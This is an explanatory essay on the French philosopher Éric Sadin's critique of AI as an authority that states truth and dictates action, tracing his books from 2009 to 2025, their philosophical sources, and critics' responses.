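# Éric Sadin's account of AI as a power that states truth and dictates action

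## Éric Sadin and the French critique of technology

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has criticised digital technology, and above all artificial intelligence (AI), in ten books since 2009. He argues that people and institutions have come to treat the output of computer systems as the truth about a situation. Because that output usually points to something to do next, they do it, without anyone weighing the matter first or having to answer for it afterwards. In an interview published in Portuguese by the Brazilian institute IHU (2020), Sadin warned that humanity is equipping itself with an organ that does without humanity and its right to decide.

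Pizarro Contreras (2021), in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, uses the shortest route home as an example of the kind of intelligence Sadin means, in which software imitates one narrow piece of human reasoning and makes it far more effective. A driver types in an address, the phone marks a route, and the driver follows it. The route may well be the quickest, but Sadin's complaint still stands because it concerns who did the judging. The driver didn't compare the roads and, after a year of following the phone, perhaps couldn't. The stakes are higher in the examples Roger-Pol Droit gives in *Ainsi naquit la vérité artificielle*, his review of Sadin's 2018 book, which mentions algorithms that settle hiring, diets, bank loans and medical treatment. A bank clerk who refuses a loan because the score is low lets software decide, as the driver did, but the decision affects someone else.

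Sadin looks at devices already in use and asks what happens to the people who rely on them. His account does not depend on AI having desires of its own. Some of the best-known writing on the dangers of AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, instead deals with systems that might escape human control and take power. Pizarro Contreras compares the two thinkers and finds that Bostrom's forecasts go far beyond Sadin's.

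### The books and their readers

Sadin came to the subject from art and theatre. In *Gesellschaft der Übergriffe*, a sympathetic portrait for German readers, Leyhausen (2025) reports that Sadin taught at art schools in Toulon and Lausanne and was a visiting professor at a media-arts institute in Gifu, Japan. His early interest in digital matters was in signs and language, but his books became increasingly political.

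| Year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Surveillance globale* | Cameras, biometrics, location data, and people who watch one another |
| 2011 | *La Société de l'anticipation* | Software that forecasts what people will do |
| 2013 | *L'Humanité augmentée* | The transfer of decisions to software |
| 2015 | *La Vie algorithmique* | Life under constant data collection |
| 2016 | *La Silicolonisation du monde* | The willing worldwide adoption of Silicon Valley's outlook |
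| 2018 | *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* | AI as an authority on what is true |
| 2020 | *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* | Social media and the end of a common world |
| 2021 | *Faire sécession* | "A politics of ourselves" (the subtitle) |
| 2023 | *La Vie spectrale* | The metaverse and generative AI |
| 2025 | *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* | Generative AI in language, images and skilled work |

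If Sadin has a system, Pizarro Contreras finds its core in the four books from 2013 to 2018. Sutherland's *Technocritique and its limits* (2025), the fullest treatment in English, works from the same four. Readers who want a shorter version can turn to *Penser à temps* (L'échappée, 2025), which collects op-eds and interviews from 2013 to 2025.

In France, Sadin is mostly a press figure. Sutherland cites Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow, who found that he is the most outspoken and most often cited critic of Silicon Valley in the French news media. He writes for *Le Monde*, *Libération* and *Le Figaro*, and says he writes in anger. When his latest book came out, *Libération* (2025) noted that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as an unusually clear-sighted whistle-blower. The publisher L'échappée claims in its sales sheet for *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025) that each of his books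 has sold more than 15,000 copies, which seems plausible for an author so often in the papers.

Outside France, Sadin is better known to Spanish readers than to English or German ones. Three of the four core books came out in Spanish between 2017 and 2020, and the Argentine daily *Clarín* reported in 2022 that he fills auditoriums. D'Addario (2020), writing for another Argentine paper, *Página/12*, placed him among the dystopian thinkers and quoted his typically provocative claim that Francis Fukuyama got the date wrong, and that history is ending now, with the general use of AI, rather than in 1989. Interest has spread beyond philosophy departments. Arroyo (2025), in *Éric Sadin y la inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad*, reviewed the 2018 book from a faculty of architecture in Santa Fe. In English, Sutherland knows of only one earlier substantive discussion,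 in Mark Hansen's *Feed-Forward* (2015), and it deals with the 2011 book. German readers had only a few translated newspaper pieces as of September 2025.

Part of the reason may be Sadin's humanism, his confidence that human beings have a nature and a dignity that technology can injure. Sutherland points out that humanities scholars in the English-speaking world have opposed that sort of language for decades, whereas in France it remains a respectable rallying cry for a public intellectual. Sadin's style won't have helped either. The reviewer Thibault Le Texier, whom Sutherland quotes, found him "more declamatory than argumentative", and Sutherland complains that Sadin uses history as a stock of quotations. The complaint matters because Sadin takes his central terms from other people and seldom says how far he follows them.

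### Technocritique and Ellul

The Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* once called Sadin the king of the technocritics. The engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy popularized the French word *technocritique* in 1975 as the name of a book series he edited for the publisher Seuil. François Jarrige later used it for a much longer history, from the refusal of machines to present-day protest against technoscience. In Sutherland's account, the label covers writers since the eighteenth century who share only doubt about technological progress. It includes Lewis Mumford and Ivan Illich, and French usage extends it to American authors such as Neil Postman and Shoshana Zuboff. Bernard Stiegler was as gloomy as Sadin about computation but still held that every technology is both poison and remedy.

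Some French writers mock this attitude. Régis Debray, who founded a rival approach to the study of media, describes European men of culture who put Technics and Modernity on trial before "the Court of Spirit" and can imagine only catastrophe or redemption. Daniel Bougnoux accuses such critics of using one word for many unrelated things without ever looking at how people use those things. Sutherland thinks Bougnoux's charge usually has more to do with academic posturing than with real faults, though he grants that it partly applies to Sadin.

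Sadin owes most to the sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul, who published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (in English, *The Technological Society*) in 1954. Sadin's 2018 title is the same except that it replaces *la technique* with "artificial intelligence". *Enjeu* means the stake in a wager, here the stake of the century. Ellul used *la technique* to mean the pursuit of the most efficient method in every field of life, so the term covers office routines and training plans as much as lathes. People set a goal, then measure and calculate to find the most efficient way to reach it. Ellul argued that once this approach takes hold, it spreads without outside direction, has the same features everywhere, displaces whatever is spontaneous or unsystematic, and escapes moral and political control. People come to focus on means instead of ends, and technicians gain power.

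Sadin adopts nearly all of this account and applies it to software. Even his point about truth has a precedent in Ellul, who wrote in 1977 that the computer's encoded picture of the world was coming to seem truer to people than the world they live in. Ellul added that people kept trusting this picture even when shown that the computer had made a ridiculous mistake. Sutherland convincingly identifies the rudiments of Sadin's argument in that passage.

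Pizarro Contreras identifies one real difference between Sadin and Ellul. Ellul declared technique autonomous, first of all from economics and politics, while Sadin ties it back to people: to companies that want to expand, to the politicians who court them, and to an old human wish to be rid of uncertainty and pain. This makes Sadin's position more hopeful, since people can refuse what other people have chosen. But if technique has no momentum of its own, Sadin has to explain why so many rival firms and governments push in one direction, which Ellul did not have to do. Sadin tends to answer by positing an alliance among them, which Sutherland finds implausible because the industry consists of competitors chasing profit and monopoly, often cynically.

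Sadin also leaves out Ellul's religion. Ellul, a Protestant, thought that technique strips the world of mystery and that people, who cannot live without something sacred, end up worshipping technique itself. Sadin has no theology, but Sutherland finds the same sense of sacrilege in Sadin's description of digital assistants that pose as a loving mother or a guardian angel. The human being seems to have taken God's place in Sadin's argument.

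Ellul would have objected to that. "We do not understand very well what man is," he wrote, and he thought that nothing we know would justify calling man's character sacred or any part of him inalienable. In the books that made his name, Sadin confidently measures technology against human capacities that he takes to be inalienable in all times and places, chiefly the capacity to judge and choose for oneself. But Sutherland found a passage in the earlier 2009 book where Sadin calls it naive to appeal to "the human" as something that history has corrupted and that somebody must now recover. Pizarro Contreras likewise finds the 2013 book much more sceptical than the 2018 one. In the 2013 book, Sadin coined the word *antrobologie*, from the Greek for human being, "robot" and *logos*, for a condition in which people and machines shape each other.

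The loss of this doubt creates a problem for Sadin. Sutherland argues that nobody could reach full self-determination, so any technology or institution can count as an obstacle to it. A paper map also does part of the driver's thinking, and a theory that starts from complete autonomy can't easily explain why the phone is worse. Sadin could answer that the map leaves the driver to compare the roads, while the phone provides a finished result. But that answer relies on his claims about truth and judgment, and would work just as well without a theory of human nature.

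### Truth according to Heidegger and Foucault

Sadin coined the term "aletheic power" for the authority that people grant to digital systems to state what is true. *Aletheia* is the Greek word for truth, and Martin Heidegger read it literally, as unconcealment. A statement is usually considered true when it matches the facts. Heidegger thought that something must first come into view as a particular kind of thing before anyone can make a correct or incorrect statement about it. A forest, for example, may come into view as shelter, as a holy place, or as a quantity of timber. He saw modern technology as a narrow way of bringing things into view, in which the forest is only ever timber. He warned that it drives out the other ways until people no longer notice that there were any.

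Sadin keeps Heidegger's term for unconcealment and his worry about narrowness. He writes that the digital industry confines people's relation to reality to a small number of forms, and that it presents its systems as able to uncover what human awareness misses. He hardly ever cites Heidegger, as Sutherland remarks with some surprise, and he changes the idea a good deal. Sadin treats unconcealment as a role, almost a job, that people used to hold and have given to machines, whereas for Heidegger it is not a service that one party performs for another. Pizarro Contreras adds a second difference. Heidegger thought that anyone who calls technology good or bad has not yet reached the real question, while Sadin names the companies and motives behind the technology and condemns them.

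Sadin comes close to Michel Foucault when he moves from how things appear to who has the authority to pronounce on them. Foucault's phrase "regime of truth" refers to the rules and institutions by which a society decides which statements count as true. Judges admit fingerprints as evidence but not dreams, and medical editors want a trial where newspaper editors would accept an anecdote. In *La Vie algorithmique*, Sadin says a new regime is taking shape with four axioms: the collection of information, analysis in real time, the detection of significant correlations, and automated interpretation. A navigation app roughly fits them. Phones report their positions, servers calculate speeds as the reports arrive, a cluster of slow phones correlates with a jam, and the app displays a different road, all without anyone giving testimony or raising an objection.

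Leyhausen points out that Sadin, with Foucault and Nietzsche in mind, distinguishes between computing a result, which can be exact, and presenting that result as the truth. Power comes with presenting it as the truth, so Sadin does not have to show that the machines are wrong.

Foucault gives Sadin no grounds for objecting to an algorithmic regime of truth, because on Foucault's account all societies have regimes of truth, including good ones. Sadin does object, and he takes his standard from the humanism that Foucault wanted to leave behind. In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault treated "man", the being at the centre of modern knowledge, as a recent figure and wagered that it might soon disappear, like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Sadin uses that sentence as a chapter title in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, in the part on the automation of work. Foucault was happy to make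 the bet, as Sutherland puts it, but Sadin grieves at the thought that Foucault may have won it. The subtitle of Sadin's 2018 book promises the anatomy of a "radical antihumanism", by which he means the technology industry's conviction that human judgment is defective and ought to be replaced, rather than the antihumanism of Foucault's generation.

### Anders and the question of shame

In 1956, the philosopher Günther Anders proposed "Promethean shame" as an explanation for why people would accept such a verdict on themselves. He argued that people compare themselves with the things they have made, find the things superior, and feel ashamed of their own clumsiness. So they adapt to their machines and even welcome becoming a little more like objects.

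Sadin accepts the adaptation but doubts that shame explains it. In *L'Humanité augmentée* he attributes it to faith instead, arguing that people hand decisions to machines because they expect their lives to keep improving without end. Sadin (2026), in *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Spanish edition of his latest book, makes the same point with a fable. Nightingales learn their song from their elders and compete over it every spring. One morning a few of them bring automata that produce songs on request, and nearly all the birds rush to use them, delighted to save time. He then traces the same cheerfulness through human history, from the first factories to the consumer boom after 1945, and describes a tacit contract in which people gave up using their own abilities in return for comfort.

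That seems closer than Anders's account to how most people feel about a route planner. Still, some of the shame remains, because Sadin also holds that the whole industry rests on the premise that humans are fundamentally deficient, and a person who has come to believe this is much like Anders's ashamed person. Sutherland concludes that Sadin reworks Anders's idea while casting doubt on it.

The switch from shame to contentment affects whether anything can be done, since people who gave up an ability because they liked the alternative could presumably take it up again. In 2018 Sadin was fairly confident of something like this, and wrote that no movement contemptuous of human freedom had ever gone on indefinitely without meeting resistance. By his latest book he has come to think that when large numbers of people give up an ability, they lose it for good, except for a few individuals and groups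 fiercely determined to keep it.

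## Data, surveillance and the ideology of Silicon Valley, 2009–2016

Sadin wrote about surveillance before he turned to AI. *Surveillance globale* (2009), subtitled an inquiry into new forms of control, came out four years before Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence was collecting with the help of the big technology companies. In *La Société de l'anticipation* (2011), Sadin moved from records of what people had done to forecasts of what they would do next. A phone company that knows where a customer has spent every weekday morning for a year can guess where she will be tomorrow, and a café on her way might pay for that guess. Sadin called this change an "anthropological rupture" in the book's subtitle.

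Sadin counts *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013) as part of a trilogy with these two, according to Biselli's Spanish-language review (2018). All three concern electronic systems that extend what people can know and also relieve them of judgment and responsibility. By 2013 he was writing mostly about the loss of judgment. He described a technical apparatus that keeps people's actions safe, makes their activities more efficient and anticipates their worries. He wrote that people have surrendered their "decisional independence" (Sutherland's translation) to lines of code.

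### The anthrobological condition

The word "augmented" in the title of *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013) is a little misleading, because mainly the machine grows. The book's blurb describes computation as an enlarged organ of thought that anyone can call on. The review *La humanidad aumentada* explains that Sadin's emblem for it is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The quieter part of the voyage, when the astronauts eat and exercise and leave nearly everything else to the calm-voiced computer, suits his argument better than HAL's killing of the crew, which most viewers remember but which isn't what worries him.

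Pizarro Contreras explains that the mutual shaping of people and machines in the anthrobological condition troubles Sadin because it changes how people think and endangers their autonomy while looking entirely helpful. High-frequency trading, one of Sadin's examples of automation, illustrates this. The trader chooses the program and sets its limits, the program picks the moment and the price, and the next day the trader sets new limits based on what the program did. Nobody can say exactly which of them made the trade. Sadin calls such a mixture an "organico-synthetic compound", no part of which is fully sovereign.

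Sadin also finds a new cause for Foucault's "death of man" in the systems that man built to make himself stronger, which are now taking his position. Mutual shaping is not alarming by itself, since people and writing have shaped each other for several thousand years. Sadin's case for alarm requires the relation to be lopsided, and he argues that it is, because the machines work at speeds and on scales that people can't follow. That seems right for the trader, but it's much less obvious for someone who writes a letter with a spelling checker.

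### The four axioms

In *La Vie algorithmique* (2015) Sadin divides this process into steps. The four axioms of his new regime of truth aren't axioms in a mathematician's sense, since he doesn't derive anything from them. They are closer to stations on a production line, each of which works on what the previous one sends along. Sadin himself mentions software that estimates, from a multitude of criteria, whether a person will be able to repay a loan over the years. Suppose a woman applies for one online:

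1. Information gathering. The lender collects her salary, her rent and her card payments, along with the hour at which she filled in the form.
2. Real-time analysis. Software works through all of this while she waits.
3. Detection of correlations. Among past borrowers, people who applied after midnight missed more payments. Nobody went looking for this pattern, and the lender doesn't need to know why it holds.
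4. Automated interpretation. The screen shows "high risk".

The correlation is about past borrowers, but "high risk" is a claim about this woman, who may work nights. A loan officer would have to defend that inference if she challenged it. The software makes it without giving reasons, and most of the authority that Sadin worries about comes from this.

Insurers did the rest with paper tables long before computers, though slowly. So only the speed and the automated interpretation are new, and Sadin should have said so. Sutherland complains that these books use phrases such as "for the first time in history" so often, and about so many different things, that readers can't tell what is distinctive about the present.

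Carmona (2017) points out that Sadin borrowed the expression "algorithmic governmentality" from the Belgian researcher Antoinette Rouvroy. It means governing people through forecasts about them, by adjusting what each of them sees and gets. Carmona contrasts its flexibility with how fixed institutions are. A court or a school lays down rules that anyone can read and dispute, but the woman with the loan application has no rule to dispute, because nobody forbade applying after midnight. In the same year as Sadin's book, Rouvroy and Stiegler (2015) used almost the same phrase as his for their title, *Le régime de vérité numérique*.

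Sadin's remedy at this stage was ethical. He wanted people to protect freedom and privacy, to secure good conditions for individual and collective fulfilment, and to keep public space and common goods out of private hands. In an interview with Fachin (2018) about the book, the researcher Icaro Ferraz Vidal Junior connected Sadin's notion of "technopower", a new and expanding form of power, with the growing concentration of income in Brazil and elsewhere. Sadin looked for the origins of that power in California.

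### From the counterculture to the data economy

*La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) opens in the San Francisco of the 1960s, with LSD, psychedelic music and young people tired of the Vietnam War. In Pizarro Contreras's summary, Sadin sees the Summer of Love of 1967 as the high point of this counterculture. From 1963 Clark Kerr, the university president at nearby Berkeley, promoted a rival project, the "multiversity", which would train highly qualified people for the military-industrial complex and build a "knowledge industry". The counterculture then fell apart through quarrels and fatigue. A man was stabbed to death at the Altamont festival in 1969, and Jimi Hendrix died of an overdose in 1970.

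Sadin thinks the wish for freedom survived by moving into computing, where it stopped being collective or revolutionary. The personal computer promised to liberate individuals one at a time, and Sadin treats Apple's Macintosh as the founding event even though it sold badly. An internet economy followed in the 1990s, then a "knowledge economy" in the early 2000s, in which managers tried to use their employees' creativity, without much success. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American security effort turned to internet users' communications, and Google, still a young company, became the main large-scale collector of data. The current stage began in 2007 with the smartphone, whose apps let companies make each person a different offer at any moment.

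Negro (2019), in *La silicolonización del mundo*, notes that the sociologist Manuel Castells had already traced digital technology to the spirit of 1960s campuses, and that Silicon Valley's tales of inventions in garages aren't quite accurate. On Negro's reading, Sadin adds that an attitude that once opposed the established order became that order's own ideology.

This account is persuasive as a history of manners, but it doesn't fully explain the data economy, because the turn of 2001 owed more to a terrorist attack and a frightened government than to anything in the Californian spirit. Pizarro Contreras recognises this difficulty and adds that technology often develops without a conscious plan, as people solve narrow problems and their solutions together produce something nobody expected. His examples are the comfort of portable devices and the growth of storage.

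### Why Sadin speaks of colonisation

The book's title joins "silicon" to "colonisation". In *World Siliconization*, an English extract from the book, Sadin contrasts the spread of the Californian model with historical colonisation, in which powers seized territory by force, or bought cooperation, and then carried off the wealth. Governments now import the model by choice, because they take it for a universal truth and measure the health of their economies by it. Sadin therefore calls the process self-colonisation.

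Sadin says two groups bring it about. The first is preachers, including industrialists, most economists, business schools, think tanks and the speakers at TED conferences. The second is politicians of the left and the right, who build imitation Silicon Valleys with public money. His favourite example is La French Tech, the French state's label for start-up companies. Paul-François Fournier, of the public investment bank that funds them, said that France had to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does, and the bank began in 2012 with 600 million euros for this purpose. The label's logo is a stiff, rather ungainly red cockerel. Sadin expects the eagle to eat the cockerel, and he suspects that the designers were unconsciously admitting that a cockerel will never become an eagle.

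Sadin keeps the word "colonisation" because of Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of decolonisation, who linked colonial rule to mental disorder through the dispossession it causes. Sadin sees dispossession here too. A public told that a change is inevitable doesn't deliberate about it, and individuals lose the use of their judgment when a business depends on their not exercising it. The comparison is very strained, because Fanon practised in colonial Algeria, where people had not asked to be colonised. But the point about inevitability is sound, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with colonial rule.

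Users, by contrast, consent because they feel powerful. According to Negro, Sadin thinks this feeling has been spreading since about 2010, as people carry devices that bring them what they want at a touch. Reality seems to resist them less and less, and they come to believe that they can do without institutions and intermediaries and that whatever circulates online ought to be free. Sadin calls someone in this state the "user king", and such a person is unlikely to feel colonised.

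### Technoliberalism and the driverless car

Technoliberalism is Sadin's name for the economic system that profits from this user. Liberal economies have always looked for new markets, but much of life used to stay outside trade because nobody could observe it or make an offer at the right moment. Sensors make both possible. An appliance registers a gesture, software infers a need from it, and a company sells either the inference or a product to meet the need. The user's response then provides more data. In a line that Negro quotes, Sadin calls the data economy "the integral economy of integral life".

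Negro distinguishes technoliberalism from technolibertarianism, a political outlook that Sadin finds in the same people. Technolibertarians see society as an information system that algorithms could keep in balance. They want to be free of politics, which Sadin defines as people's capacity to decide things together while they disagree.

The driverless car is Sadin's most detailed example. In *La inteligencia artificial*, a chapter from the 2016 book, reprinted in the journal *Nueva Sociedad*, Sadin (2019) starts with how Google's prototype operates. Its sensors register the road and the surrounding vehicles, servers supply maps and traffic reports, and the car acts moment by moment on an interpretation of this information. The four axioms are therefore at work in the car.

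Google justified building a driverless car by pointing to the failings of human drivers. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, said that his cars could attend to hundreds of objects in every direction and never became tired, irritable or distracted. Some prototypes had been in accidents, which the company attributed to manual driving, and Urmson thought even this showed that the cars compared well with human drivers. Sergey Brin, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, hoped that the public would come to see driverless cars as safer, because human beings have so many limits. This reasoning is hard to refute, because crashes under manual control and uneventful trips under computer control both count as evidence that the machine drives better than people.

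Sadin then turns to the passenger, who has time and attention to spare because she no longer has to watch the road. The car might read her face, estimate her physical and mental state, even follow her conversation, and then suggest things to do, like the entertainments host at a holiday club. If she looks tired, it could propose the nearest pharmacy, or a hotel or restaurant to suit her profile. It could also arrange for her to meet people in the area. In Sadin's summary, people are under orders to do as little as possible and to spend a lot.

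One half of the example is weaker than the other. Sadin mocks the "dream of zero accidents" but gives no accident figures, and he doesn't say what a person loses by not driving. If self-driving cars do save lives, Urmson's low opinion of drivers is correct, and anyone defending human error would need to explain why it is worth the deaths. Such a defence may exist for the errors of judges or doctors, but it's hard to think of one for a driver who falls asleep on the motorway.

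Sadin's account of the cabin is much more convincing, although it was a forecast and he names no company that had built such a thing. When the tired passenger is told "Stop here and rest," the message is both sensible safety advice and an advertisement for the hotel. Both come from the same reading of her face, and she cannot know whether the car would have suggested the stop if the hotel hadn't paid. She could reasonably object to this even if she accepted everything the engineers say about human attention.

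### The charge of antihumanism

Sadin thinks the industry's view of drivers reflects its view of people in general. He argues that people are ceasing to see themselves as the only ones able to judge, because systems presented as knowing better have taken over that role. He says they are also ceasing to act using their own minds, senses and knowledge, as software increasingly acts for them. He cites IBM's medical system Watson, whose assessments some insurers already preferred to those of doctors, and Ross, a program that reviews case law for an American firm. He also quotes the investor Andy Kessler, who said the best way to create productivity was to get rid of people.

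In Sadin's account, digital assistants bring AI's judgments into everyday life. He compares AI with the superego, Freud's term for the inner authority that corrects a person, and expects it to make up for everyone's failings and guide them toward the truth. (He had already written a novel, *Softlove*, about an assistant that advises its owner on everything and falls in love.) In the same chapter, he dismisses warnings of human extinction as fantasy, but he expects people to stop judging and acting for themselves.

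In the passages that Sutherland translates, Sadin objects that Silicon Valley treats hesitation, doubt and mistaken judgment as faults to be fixed, whereas he thinks they are part of being a free person. He draws on Hannah Arendt's view that totalitarian regimes try to eliminate spontaneity. Negro considers this argument the book's most significant contribution, because it identifies a loss that people could suffer even when every service works well.

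But Sadin generalises too quickly from particular claims. An engineer can think that drivers get tired without thinking that humanity is deficient. Kessler's remark comes closest to supporting the general claim, but it is about costs. Sadin also quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, who said that machines would rarely replace people and that creative and caring occupations had a good future. Sadin dismisses this as feigned good faith. If he treats engineers' boasts as evidence for his charge and their modest statements as insincere, nothing an engineer says could count against it.

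Antihumanism better describes the effect of these products, when they succeed, than the beliefs of the companies that sell them. A company can profit when its customers don't judge for themselves, whether or not it has any view of human nature.

### Rival firms and a common purpose

From this follows Sutherland's main objection to the thesis, which is that rival firms don't make an alliance. Sutherland thinks the present state of affairs came about largely by accident. By 2018 Sadin was calling the alliance "implacable" and counting politicians, scientists and interest groups among its members.

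He adds that Sadin despises the industry's language but takes its wildest announcements at face value, so that his criticism ends up agreeing with the advertising. This is half right. Sadin distrusts the industry's motives but believes in its products. He can be sceptical, as when he writes in the 2016 book that no industrial movement has ever rested so much on conjecture and so little on results. A few chapters later, however, he describes Watson as constantly reading the medical literature and refining its expertise, and says the car is about to become a travelling shop.

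Sadin's style doesn't make him wrong, but it leaves readers to work out which of his sentences report something and which predict it. Thibault Le Texier, reviewing Sadin for the journal *Quaderni* in 2014–2015, before the book on Silicon Valley, called him declamatory and compared his books to science-fiction essays made from mostly non-scientific materials. The comparison still fits in 2016, when Sadin explains the legal program Ross by comparing it with a humanoid robot in the Swedish television series *Real Humans*. Ouellet (2023), in *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin*, accepts much of Sadin's diagnosis in the books of 2020 and 2021 but warns readers about the pretentious prose.

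Sadin could answer the objection about unity by giving up the idea of an alliance. His 2016 book already offers an alternative in its call for an "epidemiology of representations", a phrase from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. Sperber studied how ideas spread from one mind to another, and how many small acts of copying add up to a large social pattern that nobody has to plan. A mayor opens a start-up incubator because the next town has one, and a minister funds both so as not to look behind the times. Rivalry speeds this up. Rivals can also want the same things without cooperating, as when two competing supermarket chains on the edge of a town both want a wider road and a bigger car park.

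Irénée Regnauld describes a case of this kind in *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique, 2026). At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American vice-president J. D. Vance told Europeans in effect to stop regulating AI. The day before, Emmanuel Macron had announced 109 billion euros, mostly private money, for new data centres in France. Regnauld concludes that what the press treated as a clash of powers hid an agreement, since everybody there wanted to digitise everything. Like Sutherland, he insists that the technology sector is not a single ideological bloc, but he still finds a common direction.

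Missika and Verdier (2026) make a similar observation in *L'avenir du technofascisme*, where they introduce an interview about Donald Trump's second term. They write that reactionaries and champions of technology have converged around him because they share enemies, including democratic institutions and international law, rather than principles. Such an alliance can do damage, but it wouldn't qualify as the single "Siliconian" philosophy that Sadin describes.

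The reply lets Sadin keep his claim of convergence, but he can no longer explain it by a spirit that everyone involved shares. He then has to say why this particular model spreads so well when many other ideas with enthusiastic advocates have failed.

### Durand's economic explanation

In *Techno-féodalisme* (2020), which Darcillon reviews in some detail in *Digital Serfs*, the economist Cédric Durand explains how the lively competition of earlier decades had produced monopolies by the 2000s. He argues that digital companies' assets are mostly intangible. Data and software can serve any number of customers, whereas a factory owner eventually has to build another factory. Returns therefore increase as a digital company grows, and the biggest company has an advantage that smaller ones can't match. It also earns more from patents and because users want to be where other users are. Economists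 call such income rent, because it comes from controlling something that others need. A small innovative company therefore has to become large to survive.

People then find it hard to leave. Consumers who drop out risk social isolation, and producers risk losing access to the market. Uber's drivers are legally independent but have no say over fares or the length of rides. Durand compares this with feudalism, in which peasants organised their own work but were not free to leave, and the lord who owned the land took a share of what it yielded.

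Durand and Sadin often look at the same facts. Sadin describes the start-up as a pretty little animal that grows up wanting to crush its competitors and conquer the world, and he calls this a syndrome. Durand can explain the same behaviour by increasing returns. The alliance he describes is also smaller and more believable than Sadin's. In his account of the "Silicon Valley consensus", a conservative think tank, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, joined forces with veterans of the counterculture such as Stewart Brand, and the Clinton administration then adopted their strategy in the 1990s. European governments followed with the Lisbon strategy of 2000, which aimed to make the European Union the world's most competitive economy by 2010, but Europe's share of world output has kept shrinking.

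Like Sadin, Durand thinks companies now want to steer behaviour, not just predict it. But rent doesn't explain why people believe a machine, since a company can collect rent from people who don't believe it. Uber's drivers accept the fare because they can't change it, whereas a driver who follows her phone's route could ignore it at any time. If a public body took over the navigation service and ran it free of charge, without advertising, Durand's objection would no longer apply, but Sadin's would remain because the driver still wouldn't be comparing the roads herself. The two theories cover different kinds of dependence, and Sadin's book suffers because he tries to explain both as the result of an outlook.

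The feudal comparison also has limits. Darcillon recalls the historian Robert Brenner's explanation of the crisis of feudalism, in which lords took so much from the peasants that the peasants couldn't look after the land, and then spent it on war and display. He wonders whether the digital version faces a similar crisis, which Durand doesn't discuss explicitly. Macron's 109 billion euros suggest at least one difference, since the modern lords are investing on a huge scale, though some of that spending may turn out to be display.

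### French technology criticism in 2025 and 2026

Sébastien Broca covers much of the same history as Sadin in *Pris dans la toile* (2025) and finds the turning points in the law. He worked from a thousand French and American documents, including many court decisions. According to Alexandre's summary in *Les ruses de la raison numérique*, libertarian programmers and civil-liberties groups fought in the 1990s to have online expression recognised as a fundamental freedom, and largely won. Courts and legislators limited companies' liability for what their users posted, and the companies grew enormous under this protection. Sadin also describes freedom turning into domination, but Broca can cite the rulings and show who argued for them.

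Broca sorts the critics of digital technology into four types. Conservatives see an anarchic space that needs policing, liberals fear for civil liberties and fair markets, social critics attack exploitation, and ecological critics attack the damage to the environment. Sadin doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. He is closest to the liberals, though he would strongly object to being grouped with them, and the scheme hardly covers his main concern, which is who does the judging. Broca says all four types have failed to stop the big companies. Alexandre finds this too fatalistic and blames the term "big tech", which suggests a uniform group of firms with permanent control over events. Kodak, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo all once looked permanent. Broca, like his fellow French critic Sadin, evidently makes the industry seem more stable than it is.

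Regnauld sees a problem with the word "colonisation", which Europeans now use freely about American technology. It allows the French to think that the trouble comes from abroad, when American technology has plenty of enthusiasts in France. He cites a 2024 speech in which the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, used the word "simplification" twenty-four times to describe bringing AI into public administration. The criticism applies less to Sadin, who was already blaming French ministers and public money in 2016, and who made the same point as Regnauld by adding "self-" to "colonisation".

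Regnauld also thinks that critics can no longer get far by claiming that the systems don't work. The French are among the heaviest users of generative AI in the world, and language models are already changing many jobs. That leaves criticism on moral grounds such as justice or autonomy, which Sadin has always written. Regnauld complains that some of these critics demand a halt to AI without challenging the capitalist order that finances it. Sadin attacks profit on nearly every page, and he notes that start-ups create few jobs, most of them insecure. But he seldom asks who should own the machines instead, and Ouellet found no social classes in the books that followed. Regnauld wants unions, public services and local authorities to decide together which technologies to build, which to cut back and which to put under democratic control. In 2016 Sadin asked people not to buy the products, a programme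 that Negro calls an idealist illusion because it addresses citizens only as consumers.

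## AI as a power that states truth and orders action, 2018

Sadin's 2016 book treated AI as one component of Silicon Valley's outlook. *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle* (Sadin, 2018) spends almost 300 pages on AI alone. In a newspaper article that year, Sadin (2018) complained that commentators kept missing the most remarkable thing about AI, which was that people had to submit to the equations of their own artefacts, mainly to serve private interests.

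In the book, Sadin argues that digital systems, which once stored information, now interpret situations, and that people consider these interpretations more reliable than their own. Each interpretation calls for an action and comes too fast for anyone to examine. In his account, usefulness ends up as the only standard for judging what to do.

### From storage to command

Sadin thinks that digital systems only stored and sorted information until about 2010. Since then, he says in an interview published in Portuguese by IHU Unisinos (2020), they have also made expert assessments of reality, often in real time. His example is Waze, a navigation app that picks out the best route. In Sutherland's translation of the book, these systems now disclose "the import of situations of all kinds".

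The date is approximate, since Sadin traced automated interpretation in his 2016 book to the expert systems of the early 1990s, which could diagnose the state of an aircraft engine during maintenance. Around 2010, smartphones began putting such assessments in front of ordinary people all day.

Roger-Pol Droit's review, *Ainsi naquit la vérité artificielle*, describes the change as a shift from machines as prostheses to machines as imitations of the brain. Sadin doesn't think the imitation succeeds. In an interview with Carmona (2020) for *Clarín*, he said that talk of "synaptic" chips and "neuronal" processes is an abuse of language, because it makes replacing human intelligence with software look natural. He prefers to call AI a mode of rationality that tries to optimise any situation and serves all sorts of interests. His argument therefore requires only that people trust software more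 than they trust themselves, even if the software understands nothing.

According to Sadin, people accept AI's authority because the systems work far faster than humans, pick up patterns that nobody had noticed, and keep improving. Arroyo attributes this authority to the speed and efficiency with which AI performs any task. Pizarro Contreras adds that people in modern culture readily infer that a result is true because it is a number. Sadin told Kukso (2020), of the daily *La Nación*, that many people had welcomed automated diagnosis as if doctors no longer knew how to diagnose. Then the pandemic came, and hospitals turned out to lack staff and beds.

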